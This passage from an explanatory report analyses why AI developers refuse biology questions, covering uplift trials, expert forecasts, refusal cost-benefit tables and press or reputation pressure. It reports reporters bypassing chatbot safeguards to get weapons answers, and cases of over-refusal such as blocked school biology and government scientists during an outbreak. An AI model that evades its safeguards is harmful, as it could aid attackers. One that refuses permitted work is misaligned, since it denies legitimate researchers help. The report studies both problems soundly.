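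## What experts agree on and where they disagree

Experts agree that a biological attack could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether chatbots make one more likely. Nobody has good evidence of how much refusals help. The agreement gives companies ample reason to refuse explicit weapons requests, but it is much less useful for deciding how to handle dual-use requests, where refusing also hinders legitimate work.

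### Few dispute how bad an attack could be

According to Anthropic, every safety framework that a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. That is a lot of agreement among competitors, given how many other ways criminals could misuse their general-purpose models. National-security officials share the worry. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that respondents worried most about biology that could start a pandemic, and less about chemical attacks.

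This agreement concerns only organisms that spread from person to person. Companies' filters also block questions about toxins, which don't spread, so companies can't justify those blocks by pointing to the death toll of a pandemic.

Experts who agree that an attack would be terrible don't necessarily expect one. Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It says its own staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

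### Do chatbots make an attack more likely?

Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of the survey's respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The questions on biological weapons were optional, so the figure probably leaves out many of the 111 respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey.

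Biologists seem to agree less than security experts do. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the survey, was surprised by how much the security experts agreed. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, she contrasts them with people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists think existing protections are sufficient.

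Some of the doubt is about the research itself. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the studies available at the time and described them as early, often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. Researchers have since run larger experiments, and the results depend heavily on whether participants were given a written task or a practical one.

### Better plans and better test scores

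In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, the largest experiment of its kind up to then. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. They answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of ten without knowing which ones came with AI help.

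GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one, but a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, so refusals may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

Anthropic's results changed as its models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier trial in which Anthropic found no significant benefit for 30 experts using Claude 3. In the later planning trial, the gain over the internet alone was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison lists no significance test for those two ratios, but they fit Anthropic's decision to put its classifiers on Opus 4 and not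 on Sonnet 4.

The largest gains came on difficult biology questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Novices who could consult several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI did better than the experts, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

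The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. A more skilled user might gain more. But the experiments didn't require anyone to grow cells or handle viruses, and a plan that a grader rates highly can still fail in a laboratory.

### The randomised laboratory trial

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A METR researcher worked with the non-profit Active Site to test whether such a model could help a beginner do real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, the largest so far.

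The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favourable one afterwards.

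AI made no significant difference on the main measure, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The details are less reassuring. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

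The trial also had less power to detect a benefit than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It probably rules out a very large benefit from mid-2025 models for beginners working alone, but not a moderate one.

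It is also unclear how well the trial represents a real attacker. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry one project from beginning to end, all of which would make an attacker's job harder. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others and already have some training.

### Were the hands or the advice at fault?

The results may have been disappointing because beginners lacked the manual skill to use good advice, in which case better models wouldn't help much. If the advice was bad instead, each new model would make success more likely.

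*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, used participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to examine the task of joining pieces of DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

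That changes the apparent success rate of the manual work from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). Many of the others failed at a step that a better chatbot could have got right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit from newer models, though only another trial could show that beginners would turn the better advice into results.

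No such laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results. Reflection AI said in its report on Beam that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The closest evidence comes from planning exercises, such as Anthropic's with Mythos 5.1. The best laboratory evidence is therefore on models well over a year old, while companies are setting their filters for much stronger ones.

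### How hard is laboratory work?

Experts who doubt that chatbots matter much usually point to tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing and can't easily write down. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compares viruses to complex machines and doubts that an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. A 2025 report by the US National Academies also stressed that laboratory work is difficult.

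Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that this barrier is weaker than safety tests assume. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a difficult virology procedure. They conclude from this that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

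Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. One determined man succeeded with chemicals, but we can't infer from that how many others would fail with living material. Nobody followed the chatbots' instructions in a laboratory, and in the randomised trial, beginners with newer models rarely finished the core tasks.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues (2026), who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, make a more careful version of the argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They write that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need weeks to months to learn to follow a long procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that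 expert judgement is a real obstacle, but think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

Each side can find support in the trial. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given the materials. But five people with hardly any laboratory experience completed them in eight weeks without a teacher or AI.

The two sides are closer on people who already have scientific training. Palacios thinks AI could become far more dangerous in their hands. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work at a top-security US laboratory, said the main problem for experienced people may be turning a virus into a weapon, not making the virus. If they are right, a trial with beginners measures the less important risk, and a filter designed to stop beginners, like the one on Opus 4, misses the users who could gain most.

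### What forecasters expect

Surveys can quantify these opinions, though the estimates vary enormously. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

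An extra 1.2 percentage points amounts to an average of at least 1,200 additional deaths a year, because an epidemic of that kind kills at least 100,000 people.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen fivefold.

A second panel disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people after o3 had passed that test. The panel's median estimate of the chance of a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. Its definition also included accidents, such as a laboratory leak, so only part of the 0.3% concerns attacks. Either the panel didn't know about o3's result or it thought the test mattered less to real risk than the first panel had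 supposed.

The second panel also predicted the results of the randomised trial, and most of its members overestimated how many beginners would succeed. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists overestimated the most, expecting 30% and 40%. Forecasts so far above the actual results do not fit a simple contrast between alarmed security officials and sceptical biologists.

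After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who replied again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. So these forecasters do respond to evidence about what chatbots can do, but their first-round estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

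### Do refusals reduce the risk?

Experts generally favour safeguards. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 69% of respondents rated technical safeguards at four or five out of five for reducing catastrophic AI risks. The ratings covered every kind of AI catastrophe and many kinds of safeguard, so they only weakly support refusing biology questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic rose to 1.25% in this scenario, but fell to 0.4%, almost back to where it started, with two kinds of protection in place. Developers would keep their leading models closed and make their safeguards hard to get around, and a law would require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

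A chatbot's refusals are only part of that package. Many developers publish their models' weights. If the experts attributed most of the fall to DNA suppliers, it is weak evidence about refusals. The starting assumption also goes far beyond what the trial found.

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards. The models were mostly from before mid-2025, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the one with Anthropic's strictest protection. Newer filters would probably stop more. But the result shows that a company's safeguards can slow very few people down.

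Hong and colleagues couldn't measure the value of refusals because they had switched the classifiers off. A better experiment would give one group a model with its filter, another the same model without it, and a third only the internet. No published trial appears to have done this, although companies could learn more about their filters from it than from another test of their models' knowledge.

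Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to restrict a wider range of biology and open it only to approved users. Marshall and colleagues want narrower restrictions because they think only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. Both support refusals, but Esvelt's approach would block many questions that Marshall and colleagues want answered.

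### A small chance of a very large loss

Companies can defend refusals without showing that an attack is likely. The argument has four premises:

1. A successful attack could kill a very large number of people.
2. Unrestricted chatbots would add at least slightly to the chance of one.
3. Refusals remove some of that added chance.
4. The deaths they prevent, on average, outweigh the harm they do to legitimate users.

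If all four are true, companies should refuse. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose unrestricted chatbots would add one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that refusals would prevent only a fifth of these attacks, because the other attackers would get round them or use an open-weight model. Refusals would then save an average of 200 lives a year.

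Suppose they also block 10 million harmless requests a year, or 50,000 for each life saved. If each block wastes five minutes, that adds up to about 4,200 hours per life saved, roughly two years of one person's working time. Most people would think saving a life is well worth that much time.

The serious objection is that some blocks cause delays far longer than five minutes. Medical research also saves lives, so delaying it can lead to deaths. Suppose the filter slows work on a drug that will save 10,000 people a year once doctors can use it. The table shows how long the delay to that one drug would have to be to cancel out the benefit of the refusals, depending on how much danger chatbots add.

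| Yearly chance of an attack added by chatbots (invented) | Average lives saved by refusals each year | Delay to the drug that costs as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 73 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 7 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 18 hours |

In the bottom row, a filter that delayed the drug by one day would do more harm than good that year. The rows differ by a factor of 100, which is less than the spread between forecasters in the second panel. Reasonable people could therefore accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether to block a vaccine researcher's question.

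Defenders of strict filters can reply that a filter will rarely delay a whole drug, because a blocked scientist can usually turn to a weaker model, a colleague or a vetted-access programme. This is a good reply where vetted access works, but a weaker one for a small laboratory that can't get that access. Some of the delayed research would also protect people from epidemics, so delaying it adds to the danger the filter is meant to reduce.

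Supporters of refusals can also assume a larger loss. A pandemic might kill far more than a million people, and if the death toll were high enough, even a tiny probability would justify blocking almost anything. But that reasoning would apply well beyond chatbots. Participants in both groups of the randomised trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and few people think YouTube should remove its laboratory tutorials.

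### Is agreement on severity enough?

The severity of a biological attack can't justify refusals by itself, because refusing would save nobody if chatbots added nothing to the danger or if every attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

But companies don't need experts to agree on the other premises. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their strict safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models could help a novice. When the possible loss is this large, doubt is enough to justify a precaution with very little downside, such as refusing explicit weapons requests. Even an expert who thinks chatbots add almost no danger has little reason to want those requests answered.

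Refusing dual-use requests, unlike refusing explicit ones, can hold up useful research. Whether that delay is justified depends on how much danger chatbots add and how much of it refusals remove, the two points on which experts have the least agreement or evidence. Similarly, the flagship models' test results are nearly uniform on explicit requests but vary widely on dual-use ones.

Agreement on severity also can't explain why refusals increased. Experts already thought a pandemic would be catastrophic in 2023, when chatbots had far fewer safeguards. By 2025, models had begun to beat virologists on tests, which changed opinions about likelihood. Agreement on severity can't explain why companies differ either, since Mistral and DeepSeek have access to the same research as Anthropic but their models refuse far less.

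## Press exposure and company reputation

Mistral and Anthropic can read the same research on biological weapons, but they have different reputations to protect. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, so it would presumably lose more than most companies from a news story about its chatbot helping a terrorist.

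If fear of bad press keeps the filters in place, companies should tighten them after embarrassing reports, especially in the products that reporters exposed. Investigations by NBC News and *The New York Times* offer a rough test. OpenAI made few visible changes afterwards. Google became stricter, but it may have had other reasons.

### NBC News and OpenAI's smaller models

NBC News reported in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) that reporters had bypassed the safeguards on four OpenAI models and obtained hundreds of answers about weapons, some of them biological. The two open-weight gpt-oss models gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts. Safeguards failed 93% of the time on the older o4-mini and 49% of the time on GPT-5 mini.

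GPT-5, then ChatGPT's flagship, refused all 20 times. The latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok also refused. But ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-5 mini, a weaker model, once they had sent more than ten messages in five hours. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten gpt-oss answers about biological weapons and thought they were unlikely to work as complete instructions.

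OpenAI replied that such requests break its rules, that it constantly refines its models and that it holds contests to find weaknesses. Google and Anthropic said they had several layers of safeguards, and xAI didn't respond. NBC News had sent OpenAI its findings before publication, but several of the models still seemed vulnerable when the story appeared.

The NBC News story can't explain why GPT-5 refused, because OpenAI had applied its High safeguards to that model two months earlier. There is also little sign that the story led OpenAI to protect its cheaper models better. Seven months after it ran, GPT-5.4 Mini still answered most of RefusalBench's openly malicious requests, even without any attempt to get around its safeguards. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness that NBC News found, but it left the cheaper model much less protected than the flagship.

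OpenAI also made no obvious change after the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in July 2026, though it said it had already strengthened the safeguards involved.

### The New York Times and three companies' chatbots

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, drew on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, supplied examples from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A scientist who requested anonymity alleged that Google's Deep Research had given substantial, though partly inaccurate, help with making a dangerous virus. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described an alarming session with an unreleased chatbot that he had been hired to test by a company he couldn't name.

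The three companies said the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. They differed on what they were doing about such requests:

- Google said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" ones, including the anonymous scientist's. Its own biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations with an older Gemini model harmless.
- Anthropic said it had set aggressive refusal thresholds for biology, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".
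- OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples didn't "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", and that it worked with biologists and the government on safeguards.

The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't neutral. But it showed the transcripts to seven outside experts, some of whom found them worrying.

The article also describes changes that companies made before any public embarrassment. The company that hired Relman added some safeguards after his tests, though he thought they were inadequate. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about one agricultural threat. When the *Times* asked about that threat, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it offered the older version deliberately, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

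OpenAI likewise credits joint testing with US and British government institutes for stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Private warnings therefore seem to have led to more changes than newspaper stories did. Their effects are hard to separate completely, since a company may fix a privately reported flaw because it fears the press will cover it later.

### Did Google respond to the *Times*?

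Google's stricter filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared some time between mid-May and 2 July, within a few months of the article.

The *Times* mentioned a new report that ranked Google's latest model below other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology prompts, which gave Google a particular reason to be embarrassed.

The dates don't fit perfectly, though. Google told the *Times* in April that its newest models would no longer answer the worst requests, but in May Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered more than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Google may have trained the model to refuse a small number of extreme requests, which would make its statement true but unrelated to the later filter. It may have protected the Gemini app first, which wouldn't affect BioTIER's results because BioTIER tests models through a direct connection. Or Google's spokesperson may have described a filter that wasn't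 ready.

Google may also have acted for reasons unrelated to the newspaper, such as the results of its own private runs of BioTIER. It may already have been building the filter, since Gemini 3 Pro had reached an internal alert threshold and a good classifier takes time to train. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a single bypass, which gave every developer a new reason to be cautious, and European fines were due to become possible in August. But neither pressure made OpenAI's or xAI's models stricter.

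Better evidence could separate these explanations. If Google's records showed that work on the filter began before April, the article couldn't have prompted it, though it might have sped it up. Weekly tests would have dated the change to within days rather than seven weeks. The filter's scope would also be evidence, since a company worried mainly about headlines would concentrate on the subjects in the *Times*' transcripts and protect the older models that reporters could still use. Retesting Gemini 2.5, which was permissive, would show whether Google had protected that older model.

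Until someone publishes such evidence, the most plausible guess is that bad publicity hurried along a filter Google already had reason to build.

### Bad publicity for refusing too much

Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to refuse less. Fable 5's refusal to discuss school-level biology became a running joke, and the report that Claude had blocked government scientists during an outbreak was more seriously embarrassing. Complaints about over-refusal are likely to be more common because any user can post a silly refusal online, while very few people ever see a dangerous answer.

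Anthropic narrowed its biology filter two months after the jokes began. The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to ridicule, about as strongly as Google's timing suggests that Google was responding to the *Times*. But Anthropic had said at launch that it wanted to narrow the filter as soon as possible, so, like Google, it may have done what it already planned.

Batalis told NBC News that a chatbot can hardly tell a student writing a term paper on how viruses spread from a terrorist planning an attack. The company looks bad if its chatbot helps the terrorist or refuses the student, so concern for reputation doesn't settle how to handle dual-use requests. But it does favour refusing explicit weapons requests, because newspapers won't criticise a company whose chatbot turned away a would-be poisoner.

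A different restriction has already harmed Anthropic. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's dispute with the US Department of War, which began after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

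### What investors are told

Anthropic gave that warning in its S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, and about 90 of the document's roughly 300 pages cover risks.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage on weapons, in which Anthropic wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors seeking to develop chemical, biological, or other dangerous weapons". It conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Elsewhere, after describing cyberattacks criminals had carried out with AI, it wrote that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm".

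On liability, Anthropic told investors that the company could be harmed if its safeguards failed to prevent misuse. It added that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Being unable to insure against such a loss would give Anthropic more reason to prevent it.

Anthropic also warned that it could suffer for another company's mistake. A serious incident involving any advanced AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This makes reputation a weaker reason for any one company to be strict, because Anthropic could block every dangerous request and still lose customers after an attack planned with another company's chatbot. The shared risk also gives Anthropic a reason to want rules that bind its competitors.

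These warnings are poor evidence of what managers expect. US law requires companies to disclose risks, disclosure helps protect them from later lawsuits, and a listed risk isn't necessarily likely (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*). Zvi Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

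Shareholders will also have little power to punish Anthropic's managers for a scandal, or for losing sales by being too cautious. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The company is also legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed for its own share sale earlier in the year. Press coverage of its warnings about Grok was mainly about sexual images. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, the company told investors that some Grok modes were designed to be "more candid, direct, or less reserved". The Jerusalem Post reports that SpaceX warned it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into abusive images.

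xAI advertises Grok as a less restrained chatbot, but Grok 4.20 refused more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than any OpenAI model did. Even with that marketing, xAI gains nothing from being known for a chatbot that helps with biological weapons.

OpenAI's warnings to investors don't appear to be public. It filed its papers confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

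### What one attack could cost

The strongest version of the reputation argument is that a developer should block anything that might contribute to a mass killing. If investigators traced one to its chatbot, which hasn't happened, the developer could lose far more than it earns from biology-related use.

Anthropic's size makes it plausible that an attack would cost the company far more than it earns from biology. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If biology brought in 2% of this, a share invented for illustration, it would earn the company about $1.3 billion a year. An attack that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost it about 72 years of biology revenue.

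But an attack is unlikely in any one year, and a filter doesn't drive away all the company's biology customers. Suppose it loses the company a tenth of that revenue, or $134 million a year. The table shows how much the filter would have to reduce the yearly chance of an attack traced to Claude to pay for itself.

| Fall in Anthropic's value after an attack | Loss | Reduction in yearly chance needed |
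|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.65 billion | 1 in 72 |
| 10% | $96.5 billion | 1 in 720 |
| 100% | $965 billion | 1 in 7,200 |

For comparison, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, with or without AI, was 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. If Claude's filter prevented a tenth of that risk, which seems generous, it would reduce the chance by about 1 in 3,300. The filter would then pay for itself only if Anthropic expected such an epidemic to wipe out nearly half the company's value. The real threshold is probably lower, because smaller attacks could also ruin a reputation and only part of the lost revenue would have been profit.

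Given these numbers, reputation alone is a weak reason to block dual-use research but a much better reason to refuse explicit weapons requests, which bring in almost no revenue.

### What the reports have cost so far

The embarrassing reports have had no effect on the companies' finances that outsiders can measure. OpenAI announced a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, five months after the NBC News story, and Anthropic's reached $965 billion about a month after the *Times* investigation. Both companies might have been worth more without the bad press, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of the customers or sales they lost because of it.

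Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames weaker models, the season, and customers' dislike of Fable's data-retention rule, and doesn't mention stories about biological weapons. Anthropic uses the retained data to check for misuse, so the rule may have reduced sales more than any press reports of safety failures.

The apparent lack of victims probably explains much of this. When Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters hadn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months, it had to admit that the same fault had stopped it recording flagged messages. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then searched the old transcripts with another model. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that hadn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

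Grok's sexual images hurt people. According to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), they also led to lawsuits and investigations, and SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses.

The nearest comparable case involving biological weapons came in August 2025, when police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of preparing a toxin for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online, and Google said it didn't know enough to comment. Neither company seems to have suffered for it, but the police made the arrest before anyone was poisoned.
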